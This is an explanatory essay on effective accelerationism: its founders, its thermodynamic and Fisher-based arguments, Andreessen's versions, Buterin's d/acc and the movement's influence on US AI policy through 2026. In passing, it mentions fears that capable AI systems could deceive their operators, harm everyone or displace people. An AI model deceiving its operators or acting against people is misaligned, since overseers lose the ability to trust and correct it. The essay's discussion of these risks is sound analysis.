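# How effective accelerationism spread through founders and investors into government AI policy

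## Background: the movement, the people and the sequence of events

Effective accelerationism, written e/acc and pronounced "ee-ack", is a movement that began on Twitter in 2022. Its supporters want technology, above all artificial intelligence (AI), to progress as fast as possible with little government interference. They believe that faster progress will help solve problems such as poverty, war and climate change. They disparage opponents who warn of AI catastrophe as "doomers" and those who want to slow development as "decels" (short for decelerationists).

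For its first year the movement consisted of a few pseudonymous accounts and their followers. By late 2023 several prominent Silicon Valley investors had adopted its language, and in 2025 people from those investors' circle were advising President Trump on AI. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, Axios, 2026) describes Trump's position as an "accelerationist AI doctrine". However, "accelerationist" is a broader term than e/acc and covers anyone who favours faster AI development with few restraints, including many people who have never used the movement's name.

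### Where the name comes from

In May 2022 a Twitter user calling himself Beff Jezos, a play on the name of Amazon's founder, announced that he was "introducing effective accelerationism", or e/acc. Nadia Asparouhova recounts the launch in *Tech Strikes Back*, a sympathetic essay in the Winter 2024 issue of The New Atlantis. Several of the announcement's first readers asked what e/acc was, and Jezos later conceded that it was a bit of a "shitpost", internet slang for a deliberately unserious post. He and a handful of other pseudonymous users, many of them frustrated engineers at large technology companies, had been holding late-night audio discussions on Twitter since the early months of the Covid pandemic.

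It is not entirely clear who wrote the first text. The earliest known reference is a newsletter from the same month under four pseudonyms: Jezos, bayeslord, zestular and creatine_cycle. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Jezos and bayeslord, 2022), published two months later, is the fullest early statement of the doctrine. It refers to an "original post by Swarthy", another pseudonym that may belong to one of the four. Journalists usually treat Jezos and bayeslord as the founders.

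The name combines "effective altruism" and "accelerationism". Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do the most good, and part of it funds work on catastrophic risks from AI. Asparouhova calls the name a jab at EA, and Fortune (2023) described it as a play on a philosophy that the cryptocurrency fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried had made infamous. But EA was still in good standing when effective accelerationism launched, six months before Bankman-Fried's exchange collapsed in November 2022. The jab also targeted only part of EA, since Jezos and bayeslord complain of "anti-AGI factions of EA". AGI is artificial general intelligence, a machine able to match people across most intellectual work.

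Some outside critics think effective altruism (EA) and effective accelerationism (e/acc) have more in common than either movement would admit. Molly White, in Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, treats both as flattering labels for the same Silicon Valley techno-utopianism and greed. The philosopher Émile Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru had already grouped EA with six other technological philosophies in 2023 under the acronym TESCREAL, which Mathur (2026) explains for students in *P(doom)*. Torres later described e/acc as an extension of the same group.

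### What e/acc took from Nick Land, and what it dropped

The "accelerationism" half of the name has a longer history. Nick Land, an English philosopher born in 1962, taught at the University of Warwick. In 1995 he and Sadie Plant set up the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit there, a collective that mixed French philosophy with cybernetics, science fiction and rave music. Land argued that markets and technology drive each other in a loop that people do not control and that ends in machine intelligence. In "Meltdown", a talk he gave at Warwick in 1994, he described the Earth as "captured by a technocapital singularity" and predicted that nothing human would survive the near future. *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026), a New Yorker article about his return to San Francisco, opens with the talk. Land left academia in the late 1990s, later moved to Shanghai, and then became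 a leading writer of neo-reaction, an online movement hostile to democracy.

Nick Land did not coin the word "accelerationism", though people now associate it with him. The philosopher Vincent Lê, in *The no-human future* (2026), credits it to the theorist Benjamin Noys, who used it in a 2010 book to criticise thinkers who wanted to radicalise capitalism from within. Leftists who hoped that automation would lead to socialism then adopted the word, as did neo-Nazis who hope that terrorism will bring society down. When security agencies warn of "accelerationists", they generally mean the neo-Nazis, who have nothing to do with e/acc. In *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017), Land says the idea has arrived in waves.

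Jezos and bayeslord took the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence from Land, whom they credit in a footnote. They also use his phrase "technocapital singularity" for the point the process leads to. Like him, they do not insist that intelligence stay human. They write that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate".

Effective accelerationists dropped Land's pessimism. In Lê's reading, Land built a philosophy of human extinction, meant to undercut our sense of our own importance, and effective accelerationists turned it into a programme for solving human problems. That description fits the investors' version better than the founders'. In 2022 the founders, Jezos and bayeslord, still expected minds to move to non-biological hardware, but they welcomed the prospect. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in a manifesto of October 2023 that the "techno-capital machine"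 may be "the most pro-human thing there is".

The founders also left out Land's attacks on democracy, although their interest in an "archipelago of network states" competing for members and capital somewhat resembles the city-states he favours. They also gave people an active role. Jezos wanted an ideology in which engineers and builders are the heroes, whereas Land thinks people can at most move with a process they cannot command. In an October 2025 interview with Sobchak, *In conversation with Nick Land, the 'father of accelerationism'*, Land said "the acceleration isn't progress", which e/acc adherents would reject.

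### The people and organisations

Beff Jezos is the pseudonym of Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who worked on quantum computing and machine learning at Google and then founded Extropic, a company that designs AI hardware. Forbes identified him in December 2023, against his wishes. By then, according to Studio Dirt, his account had about 67,000 followers and he was the best-known voice of a movement that called itself leaderless. The venture capitalist Joe Lonsdale, who interviewed Verdon for his podcast, writes approvingly that Verdon started e/acc as a "cultural counterforce" to movements that sow distrust of technology. Journalists usually name one other founder, who writes under the pseudonym Bayeslord.

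Marc Andreessen co-founded Netscape, an early web browser company, and in 2009 he and Ben Horowitz founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, known as a16z. He is the most prominent investor to have used the e/acc label, and he has called Land his favourite philosopher. The firm invests in AI companies and publishes a podcast. Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) discussed the manifesto on it in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*, and Andreessen and Ellis (2025) later discussed the movement's roots in thermodynamics, among other topics, in *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen*. Garry Tan, who has also used the label, is president of Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups in their first months. He has also been active in San Francisco politics.

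David Sacks, a technology investor, was Trump's "AI czar", the White House's lead adviser on AI, for the first year of the second term. He now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, on which Andreessen also sits. He also hosts *All-In*, a podcast about technology, business and politics, with David Friedberg, who sits on the science council; Chamath Palihapitiya, a vocal Trump supporter; and Jason Calacanis, who often criticises the president on matters other than AI. Sriram Krishnan, a former a16z partner, joined the White House as senior policy adviser on AI.

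Supporters of effective altruism (EA) and the organisations they fund are on the other side. The largest EA-aligned funder of AI safety work is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is harder to place. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021 with safety as a stated purpose, and several of its founders and early investors had ties to EA. But it also builds frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, and competes for customers with firms that accelerationists admire.

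### The sequence of events

- **May 2022:** Pseudonymous Twitter users publish the first e/acc newsletter, and Beff Jezos announces the movement.
- **10 July 2022:** Jezos and bayeslord publish their *Notes* on the doctrine.
- **March 2023:** The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, calls for a pause of at least six months on AI more powerful than GPT-4.
- **June and October 2023:** Andreessen publishes "Why AI Will Save the World" and then the "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which Meyer (2023), in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, reviews sceptically.
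- **November 2023:** OpenAI's board dismisses its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returns within days; Andreessen posts "E/acc!" during the crisis.
- **December 2023:** Forbes reveals that Verdon is Beff Jezos.
- **November and December 2024:** Trump wins the presidential election with support from technology investors, then names Sacks and Krishnan to advise on AI.
- **July 2025:** The Senate votes 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI laws; later that month the White House publishes its AI Action Plan.
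- **December 2025:** Trump signs an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.
- **27 February 2026:** Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a date given in Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*.
- **May and June 2026:** Anthropic's Mythos model alarms the White House, which considers reviewing frontier models before release; Trump weakens the plan after Sacks and industry leaders object.
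- **September 2026:** Trump calls fears of AI catastrophe a "hoax" on a call to the *All-In* Summit, and an account linked to the Department of War posts that the country will never be "an effective altruist country".
- **Later in September 2026:** Trump announces a new AI czar job, and Basu reports that Palihapitiya is among the names floated for it.

### Philosophy, label and policy preference

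A person can hold the e/acc philosophy, use the e/acc label, or want AI deregulated, and none of these implies the others. Much of the disagreement about the movement's influence comes from treating them as the same thing.

Effective accelerationists think that the universe favours the growth of intelligence and that people should help it along. Rohan Pandey, an AI research engineer who organised an e/acc gathering of about 65 people, told The Independent that the work of AI builders follows from the "fundamental thermodynamic will of the universe". Other adherents in the same article have more ordinary reasons. One expects faster growth to fund repairs to the damage progress does, an argument many economists would recognise. This argument belongs to techno-optimism, the broader view that technology and markets solve most human problems.

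The label is easier to adopt than the philosophy. The Irish Times (2023) reported that Andreessen and Tan had both added "e/acc" to their profiles by September 2023. Asparouhova, who lists several other founders and investors who had taken an interest in the movement, describes such tags as a sign of solidarity. A tag shows sympathy with the movement, or at least a liking for the people in it, but it is poor evidence that someone has thought about the movement's claims about the will of the universe. Using the movement's vocabulary is even weaker evidence of belief. Altman once posted "You cannot out-accelerate me", although he had told the Senate in 2023 that OpenAI wanted to work with the government to prevent problems.

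Many people want light regulation for reasons unrelated to effective accelerationism. One is national rivalry. According to Basu, Sacks built Trump's original AI agenda on the premise that China, rather than catastrophic risk, was the overriding threat. Another is commercial interest, since investors in AI companies stand to gain when rules are few. A third is libertarian suspicion of regulators, which was common in the technology industry long before 2022.

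Labels that other people apply are even weaker evidence. Steve Bannon, a former Trump strategist and a critic of the technology industry's influence on the right, has called Elon Musk one of the top accelerationists, but Musk signed the March 2023 letter asking for a pause in training more powerful AI systems.

Some people fit more than one description. Verdon holds the philosophy, uses the label and runs a company that sells to the AI industry. Andreessen has used the label and discussed the philosophy at length, and his firm has a financial stake in the outcome. It is difficult to tell from his public statements alone which of these motivates him. Sacks clearly holds the policy preference, but Basu's article does not connect him to the e/acc name.

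Observers who agree on the sequence of events still disagree about why the ideas spread. Some credit persuasion, and think founders, investors and officials repeated the argument because they found it convincing, without anyone directing them. Others credit coordination, and think identifiable people planned the spread and distributed messages, money or tasks, openly or covertly. A third group points to interest, and thinks investors and companies adopted a doctrine that suited their business and would have sought the same policies without it. A fourth points to selection, and thinks people who already agreed found one another through the label, and politicians who already wanted light regulation chose their advisers from among them.

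## The argument for acceleration and its weak points

The argument for effective accelerationism can explain the movement's spread only to the extent that it is persuasive. Beff Jezos and bayeslord made the argument in July 2022 in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a page of bullet points that they described as quickly put together. The notes begin with thermodynamics and end with a case against regulation.

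1. Matter that receives energy from outside tends to rearrange itself so that it captures more of that energy. The physicist Jeremy England named this process dissipative adaptation.
2. The universe therefore "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and converts it to entropy (roughly, disorder).
3. Life is one result, because living things that copy themselves use up free energy faster. Intelligence is another, because it helps living things find resources.
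4. Companies and states are "meta-organisms" that compete for resources. Capitalism moves resources towards the ones that are useful to civilisation, so capitalism is itself a form of intelligence.
5. Under Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, a population adapts faster when its members vary more in fitness. A civilisation should therefore preserve variety.
6. Regulation reduces variety, and regulators rely on models too simple for the system they are trying to steer. Governments should therefore leave markets to find the uses of a new technology.
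7. People should follow the "will of the universe" by speeding the process up, whether humans or machines carry intelligence forward.

If the aim is to capture more free energy, energy use is the natural measure of progress. Adherents often use the Kardashev scale, which the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964 to classify civilisations that radio telescopes might detect. His Type I civilisation used about 4 × 10¹² watts, close to what humanity used at the time. Type II used the whole output of a star, about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, and Type III used the output of a galaxy, about 4 × 10³⁷ watts.

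The astronomer Carl Sagan later made the scale continuous, with K = (log₁₀P − 6)/10, where P is power in watts. In his version, Type I starts at 10¹⁶ watts. Humanity now uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, which gives a K of about 0.73, and would need roughly 500 times as much to reach Type I. The scale measures only energy consumption, so a civilisation could move up it while most of its members lived badly.

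### Whether England's physics supports the claim

England developed his idea from results in thermodynamics by Christopher Jarzynski and Gavin Crooks. In simplified form, the relevant result compares the probability of a microscopic process with the probability of the same process running backwards:

P(forward) / P(reverse) = e^(Q/kT)

Here Q is the heat the process releases into its surroundings, T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. A process that releases heat equal to 10 kT is about 22,000 times as likely as its reverse. The word "exponentially" in the founders' second step comes from this relationship between heat and likelihood.

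However, Jezos and bayeslord need to compare two different futures, such as one with a vast civilisation and one with none, and the formula compares a process only with its own reverse. How likely each future is also depends on how easily matter can reach it. For example, diamond would release energy if it turned into graphite, but diamonds last for billions of years because the change hardly ever starts at room temperature.

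England used this kind of reasoning to derive a minimum heat that anything must release to copy itself. That is a much weaker claim than a rule that whatever releases the most heat wins. His hypothesis of dissipative adaptation concerns how some matter organises itself when an outside energy source keeps driving it, and it does not single out brains, companies or computers.

The founders' *Notes* also slip from one term to another. Early on, they say the universe favours turning free energy into entropy, but in the passage on the "will of the universe", civilisations turn free energy into "utility". Utility is a much better goal than entropy, since a forest fire produces entropy much faster than a living forest and nobody in the movement wants more forest fires, but it is not a thermodynamic concept.

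An accelerationist can reject Jeremy England's physics and still defend most of the conclusion. The mathematician Alfred Lotka suggested in 1922 that natural selection favours organisms that capture more energy, and human history offers some support. Farmers displaced foragers, and countries that burned coal came to dominate countries that did not. This argument is reasonable for competition between societies but weaker for intelligence in general, since plants and microbes still make up most of the living matter on Earth after almost four billion years of selection.

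### Fisher's theorem and the case against regulation

Ronald Fisher, a British statistician and geneticist, published his theorem in 1930. A simple version takes a population of several types, in which type i makes up a share pᵢ and grows at a rate rᵢ. The average growth rate is r̄ = Σpᵢrᵢ. Types that grow faster than average gain share, so dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄). If each type's own growth rate stays fixed, it follows that

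dr̄/dt = Σpᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)² = Var(r)

The average growth rate rises at a speed equal to the variance in growth rates. Suppose half of an economy consists of firms growing at 2% a year and the other half of firms growing at 6%. The average is 4%, and it rises at first by 0.04 percentage points a year as the faster firms' share of the economy grows. If every firm grew at 4%, there would be no variance for selection to act on, and the average would stay at 4%.

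The result depends on conditions that economies rarely meet. Each type must keep the same growth rate, but a new technology changes every firm's prospects at once. Each type must also copy itself faithfully. In species that reproduce sexually, the result counts only the variance that offspring reliably inherit, and firms do not reproduce in anything like this way. "Fitness" here means only growth, so a computer virus that spreads quickly has high fitness.

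Selection also reduces the variation it depends on. In the example above, the slower firms dwindle, the variance falls towards zero and the improvement stops. Someone who used the theorem to guide policy might therefore want governments to break up dominant AI companies or fund unfashionable research.

A more serious problem is that some failures may not stay local. Variety helps a population when a bad variant dies without harming the others. People who worry about AI catastrophe think that one sufficiently capable and badly designed system could harm everyone, including those who had made better choices. If so, more experiments mean more chances of catastrophe. Accelerationists answer that many competing AI systems would check one another, and that the real danger is a single system under one authority. The two sides then disagree about whether defenders could contain the worst system,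 and Fisher's theorem has no bearing on that.

The founders' better argument against regulation is that no central authority can observe enough of a complex society to control it well. They also say that information degrades on its way up a hierarchy and that corruption at the top spreads downwards. This argument depends little on biology, and Friedrich Hayek made a similar case against central planning in the 1940s.

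Vitalik Buterin, a critic of e/acc who created the Ethereum blockchain, gives a good example of the problem in *d/acc* (2025). He thinks the drafters of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, fitted it too closely to the technology of the day. The bill would have required safety testing for models that cost more than $100 million to train, but Buterin points out that the Chinese company DeepSeek soon trained a state-of-the-art model for about $6 million.

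But if officials cannot predict what an AI system will do, investors cannot be sure that it is safe either. Markets also deal poorly with harms to people outside the transaction. People who bought hairspray in the 1970s had no financial reason to protect the ozone layer, which began to recover only after governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals destroying it. An accelerationist can reasonably reply that those governments were responding to measured damage, and that rules written before any damage appears are far more likely to miss the real problem. That reply works well for harms that people can repair afterwards.

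### From what the universe does to what people should do

Even if the universe did favour larger and smarter civilisations, it would not follow that people ought to help. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that statements about what is the case cannot establish what ought to be unless someone adds a value. Natural processes favour many outcomes that people rightly resist. A commenter on the *Notes* imagined a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because it is the "will of the universe" that her body should nourish younger living things.

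The founders' confidence is also hard to reconcile with their alarm about "decels". If thermodynamics strongly favours acceleration, decels should be unable to do much harm, and a movement against them should be unnecessary.

One practical accelerationist reply is that a society that stands still will lose out to societies that don't, so anyone who wants their values to survive has to keep their society growing. Buterin accepts a version of this, arguing that holding technology back is unstable without totalitarian control because whoever cheats gets ahead. He also notes that restraint has worked for long periods in particular cases, including nuclear non-proliferation. The argument is a reason to keep pace with rivals, but not to welcome the race or to reject an agreement that would slow all the rivals together.

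Another reply is to state the missing value openly, as Jezos and bayeslord do at one point when they write "if one seeks to increase the amount of intelligence in the universe". Someone who thinks that more minds and more knowledge are good in themselves has a reason to accelerate, with or without the example of England, but someone who cares mainly about the people now alive may not.

### Whether it matters who carries intelligence on

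Jezos calls himself a "post-humanist", but the founders attribute the hope of leaving biology behind only to "parts of e/acc", so adherents can reject it. The founders defend that hope by arguing that humans would never have existed if every ancestral species had feared the branches that split off from it. They also predict that future minds will find our attachment to the human form as parochial as we find the belief that the Sun goes round the Earth.

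The comparison is less reassuring for the older branches, since Neanderthals and several other human species disappeared after ours spread. The founders also hold that selection favours higher intelligence, which is close to what worries AI-safety advocates. Both sides can agree that more capable machines might displace people but disagree about whether that would be a disaster.

Much then depends on whether the machines would be conscious. If they were not, a galaxy full of them might contain nothing of value to anyone. Jezos and bayeslord say there is "no need to worry", because unconscious "zombie" intelligences would be at an evolutionary disadvantage. They treat consciousness as something that appears once intelligence passes a certain scale. They give no evidence for either claim, and scientists have no accepted theory of consciousness that would settle the matter.

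The best argument for acceleration is that a civilisation confined to one planet and one kind of body is easy to destroy, and human bodies are poorly suited to space travel. Minds that could run on other hardware would make civilisation more likely to survive. This is a reason to add machine intelligence to human life, but it doesn't justify indifference to whether human life continues.

### How Andreessen changed the argument

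Marc Andreessen brought the case for acceleration to a much wider audience with two essays in 2023. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (June 2023), he discusses five fears: that AI will kill everyone, ruin society through harmful speech and misinformation, take all the jobs, worsen inequality, or help bad people do bad things. He rejects the first four and accepts the last, for which he recommends enforcing existing criminal law and using AI for defence. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (October 2023) is a broader statement of belief in technology and markets.

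| | *Notes*, July 2022 | Andreessen, June 2023 | Andreessen, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why speed up | Thermodynamics favours larger and smarter civilisations | AI makes people more capable; the West must beat China | Growth, abundance and lives saved |
| Place of humans | No allegiance to biological life | People own and control AI | Machines work for people; the planet could hold 50 billion |
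| Opponents | "AGI alarmists" and factions of EA | Sincere "Baptists", self-interested "Bootleggers" and a "cult" | Bad ideas, among them "existential risk", "tech ethics" and the precautionary principle |
| China | A passing reference to a "CCP-style panopticon" | The greatest risk of all | Unnamed "autocratic rivals" |

Andreessen kept the economics of the *Notes*. In the manifesto he calls the market economy a "form of intelligence", cites Hayek on the limits of planning and says he believes in "embracing variance". As 404 Media reported, he linked to two of the movement's anonymous leaders, Jezos and bayeslord. Their accounts are the first two entries on his list of "patron saints".

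He also kept the ambition about energy, and wants to raise everyone to the consumption of rich countries and then multiply the total by 1,000. For the present population at the American level of roughly 9 kilowatts a person, that comes to about 7 × 10¹⁶ watts, or a K of about 1.1. Nearly all of that energy would end up as heat, equal to more than half of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. He recommends nuclear power because it emits no carbon, but it would produce this heat too. The founders' answer, that most free energy lies away from Earth, suits consumption on that scale better.

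Andreessen's version omits England, dissipative adaptation and the move to non-biological minds. He wants the same policy as the founders, Jezos and bayeslord, but directly contradicts them about what AI is. In the June essay he says AI will not turn on people because evolution has not shaped it to fight for survival. He calls it "math – code – computers" and says it is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. Jezos and bayeslord regard machine intelligence as a new branch of evolution that will compete and win.

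The toaster comparison does not answer the main worry, because software can pursue an objective without being alive. A chess program beats almost everyone without wishing to win. The literary scholar Alan Jacobs, who annotated a copy of the June essay, notes that Andreessen promises AI tutors of infinite compassion and then insists that AI is only code. Jacobs sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone, but he thinks Andreessen never gives a rational answer to whether it could. This is slightly unfair, because Andreessen asks what evidence would prove the warnings false and how anyone would know that danger was near. These are good questions, and in 2023 the people giving the warnings had not agreed on answers. Researchers can at least test parts of the warnings, such as whether a model deceives its operators.

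Andreessen added mostly economics and urgency. He cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that innovators keep only about 2% of the value they create, and concludes that innovation is philanthropic "by a 50:1 ratio". Nordhaus's figure is an average over about half a century of American business, which makes it a poor guide to an invention with unusual dangers. Nordhaus is best known for arguing that governments should tax carbon emissions because market prices leave out the damage emissions do.

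Andreessen also argues that technology raises wages by raising what each worker can produce, and that there will always be more work because human wants have no limit. Trade theory supports him in part. Even if machines become better than people at everything, it can still make economic sense to leave some tasks to people. But the theory does not guarantee that those tasks will pay enough to live on.

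In his most quoted addition, he writes that slowing AI down will cause deaths that AI could have prevented, and that those deaths are "a form of murder". People do die waiting for treatments, and regulators often overlook them. But the argument leaves out the lives that delay might save by lowering the risk of human extinction. About 60 million people die each year. If delaying AI by a year postponed a cure for 1% of those deaths, about 600,000 more people would die. With eight billion people alive, lowering the risk of extinction by one hundredth of a percentage point would save about 800,000 lives on average. The comparison therefore depends on how large the risk is and whether delay would reduce it, and calling the deaths murder settles neither question. Accelerationists may be right that delay would not reduce the risk, and might increase it by handing the lead to a less careful country.

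The new version suited politics far better than the old one because politicians could defend cheaper medicine, higher wages and victory over China without mentioning entropy, and voters could support those goals without expecting to be replaced. Andreessen's audience crossed party lines. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) reported that Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic leader of the Senate, listened to him and would host him as a star guest at his next forum on AI. The article also described a separate group of critics, many of them academics, who dismissed both Andreessen's hopes and the opposing fears as "AI hype".

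The argument about China also introduced a role for the state that fits poorly with the rest of the case for acceleration. Andreessen wants the government neither to obstruct nor to assist start-ups. He also wants government, science and industry to work "in concert" for American and Western dominance of AI. A reader who accepts the China argument may well conclude that the government should direct AI companies more closely.

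### d/acc, the main variant

Buterin proposed d/acc in his late 2023 essay "My techno-optimism". The d stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential. He agrees with the accelerationists that technology has done enormous good and that delay is harmful, but he thinks the direction of progress matters as well as its speed. He argues that builders should favour technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them, provided these do not increase the power of a central authority.

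His examples come from biology, physical infrastructure, computer security and public information. In his 2025 update he imagines a pandemic in 2042. Pocket air testers detect the new virus, buildings already filter their air, and clinics can make a vaccine from open-source instructions within weeks. People wear masks when the testers beep, and the disease dies out in two months without anyone being forced to do anything.

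Buterin explains decentralised, defensive acceleration by removing one part at a time. Without the emphasis on defence, he says, it is e/acc "but decentralized". That may prevent a dictatorship, but it leaves a world in which attack is easy and someone can take power by offering protection. Without decentralisation, it means trusting a central authority that may itself be the source of the danger. Without acceleration, it gives up the benefits of growth and cannot last.

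He says the most compelling criticism came from AI-safety advocates, who argued that if machines could match people within about three years and far surpass them three years later, there would be no time to build all these defences, and governments would have to slow the dangerous work too. He responds with two measures that most accelerationists would dislike. One is legal liability, which he would place first on users of an AI system. He also finds it reasonable to hold the companies that deploy or develop the system liable, and he suggests extending liability to the owners of equipment that an AI hacks into.

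The other is a "soft pause", which he would support only if he were convinced that liability was too weak. It would cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless they received three signatures every week from major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. Every chip would accept the same signatures, so the bodies could not switch off one country and spare another. Even so, three organisations would hold a veto over most of the world's AI, which is at odds with a philosophy of decentralisation.

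Technologies are also hard to sort into defensive and offensive. A tool that finds flaws in software, for example, helps whoever uses it first. Still, d/acc has attracted people who would not join e/acc. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism, interviewed Buterin about it and told listeners about a start-up programme named "def/acc".

### What the doctrine asks governments to do

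Accelerationists base four main demands on these arguments. None of the demands requires believing in the will of the universe, and Andreessen states only the first two directly.

- Governments should not license AI models. In May 2023 Sam Altman had suggested to the Senate that a federal agency should license the most capable ones. Andreessen argues that such barriers would create a cartel of "government-blessed" companies, safe from start-ups and free software. Large firms do often benefit from costly rules, although a licence that applied only to the most expensive models would leave most start-ups alone.
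- Developers should be free to release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Andreessen wants "no regulatory barriers to open source whatsoever", because open models spread knowledge and compete with the big companies. But a developer cannot recall a model after releasing it, and Chinese firms can download American models as easily as anyone else.
- Developers should not be liable for what other people do with their models. This follows from Andreessen's view that AI is a tool and that the law already punishes the criminals who misuse it. The argument is strongest for general-purpose models with many harmless uses. It is weaker where the developer could have prevented the harm cheaply and the user has no money to pay for it, which is why Buterin would not let developers off entirely.
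- Congress should set one light national rule in place of separate state laws. Supporters say that a small company cannot follow fifty sets of rules, and that the strictest large state would end up governing everyone, since few developers would build a different model for each state. But this demand is hard to square with the founders' enthusiasm for competing network states. By their own reasoning, fifty states with fifty AI laws would be a useful experiment.

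## How the message was designed to spread

The founders of effective accelerationism packaged this argument so that people could pass it on without following the physics. Guillaume Verdon, who posts as Beff Jezos, told the podcaster Lex Fridman in late December 2023 that the founders were "engineering what we call high memetic fitness packets of information" (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*). A meme is a piece of culture, such as a joke or slogan, that spreads because people copy it, and its fitness is how readily people copy it. Verdon also said the movement was "literally trying to polarize the tech ecosystem", in the hope that the two sides would eventually debate and find the best position together.

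In the same interview he said that e/acc had "no formal org whatsoever" and that he should not control it. This is compatible with designing the message to spread, since someone can write a message carefully and leave strangers to share it.

It is less clear how much of the design came before the success. Verdon was speaking after the movement became famous, and the claim that he deliberately engineered its spread flatters him. But he had said something similar in March 2023, when he called e/acc a "memetic warfare weapon of positivity" in a live audio discussion on Twitter. An attendee typed up the discussion as diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023). In it, the co-founder Bayeslord gives luck a larger role, recalling that the group put a joke label on beliefs many people already held and that its popularity surprised them.

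### A label anyone could add or change

The label "e/acc" came from a third member of the group, nicknamed Zesty, when they decided to troll effective altruists. It has the same form as l/acc and r/acc, which earlier accelerationists had used for their left and right wings. A user can join by adding the five characters to a display name, which then advertises the movement with every post.

Most of the people who added "e/acc" to their Twitter profiles were not famous. In *E/acc rising*, Santiago Cortés describes many ordinary users who perhaps hoped to associate themselves with Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan. The design theorist Ruby Justice Thelot compared such labels to listing your university in your profile. A less charitable Twitter user called them "pronouns for tech people".

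Nobody checks what a new adherent believes. A commenter on *What is up with e/acc*, a 2026 essay by the AI researcher Katja Grace, thinks most adherents simply like new technology and see slowing AI as they would see banning penicillin. According to another comment, many others see AI as humanity's successor. Both groups could use the e/acc suffix for years without noticing that they disagree about whether people should remain in charge.

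Verdon also invited people to alter the message. He described e/acc to Fridman as a thin framework on which others could build "forks", a programmer's word for a copy of a project that someone develops separately. He wanted many variants so the movement would be "very hard to pinpoint and stop". He argued that a movement that encourages people to leave and compete is unlikely to become a cult. Santiago Cortés counted at least seven forks by December 2023, and users were already joking about the number.

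Forking helps an idea spread because someone who dislikes one part can replace it and keep the rest, but it also meant the founders lost some control over the idea. Verdon counts Vitalik Buterin's d/acc as a fork and calls it an attempt at a middle ground between e/acc and AI safety. Buterin has since added a "soft pause" on computing power to d/acc, so the "/acc" suffix now also covers a policy that Verdon would oppose.

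### Jokes as camouflage

Verdon told Fridman that the movement grew unnoticed in its early days because its founders hid serious claims inside jokes. He said they meant to put off people who care about their status, since "it's very hard to argue with a cartoon frog". A critic who answers a joke at length looks humourless, but ignoring it leaves the claim unanswered. Verdon calls the style "meta-irony", meaning that the audience cannot tell whether the speaker is serious. His example is that the founders called thermodynamics their god.

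Brevity also protected the founders from criticism. Bayeslord said in March 2023 that they were too busy to write 50,000-word rebuttals for LessWrong, the forum that hosts much of the debate about AI risk, so they published only their principles. This made the doctrine hard to read, which "helped minimize the attack surface area" because critics had fewer definite claims to attack. Bayeslord called this effect unintentional. Verdon says the camouflage was deliberate, but he was talking about the humour rather than the lack of detail, so both may be right.

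The jokes also confused people the founders wanted to reach. In *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader had assumed the movement was ironic, and another replied that its members were mostly serious. The musician Grimes joined one of the founders' audio rooms in March 2023 and warned them, "You are freaking people out." According to The New Atlantis, she thought their manner was making non-profits panic and campaign for regulation, the opposite of what the founders wanted.

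The founders' jokes made their position hard to identify, which helped protect it from attack, but followers misread the jokes too. Bayeslord eventually told them to stop posting that e/acc opposed work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. He said the founders considered "reliability engineering" valuable.

### A named enemy

Followers can answer almost any objection with one word, "decel" or "doomer." These words also start arguments, which suited Twitter's algorithm. Verdon explained this in Manifold's *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, an interview that the physicist Steve Hsu and two colleagues recorded in June 2026 for their documentary *Machine God*. He thought the algorithm rewarded furious disagreement as much as agreement, so opinion on any subject gathered at two extremes. AI-safety advocates already held one extreme in the Bay Area, so he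 decided that Beff Jezos would take the other, whatever his own opinions were.

He also relied on volume. He could publish about 100 short posts a day, while a careful one could take him a long time and reach few readers. He acknowledged to Manifold that some people find the tone too populist, but said "you can't argue against the results".

This method misrepresents Verdon's own views. He told Fridman that as Beff he made his own thoughts more extreme, although he felt that he and the character had since merged. He was fairly moderate in the interview. He said that whoever deploys an AI system should be liable for what it does, and that independent auditors would emerge because customers would want them. He added that he would favour AI-safety work if nobody else were doing it. Many of the people he calls decels would agree with all of that but disagree with him about whether markets will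 produce enough safety without regulation. That disagreement is narrower and more useful than the one between Beff Jezos and the doomers.

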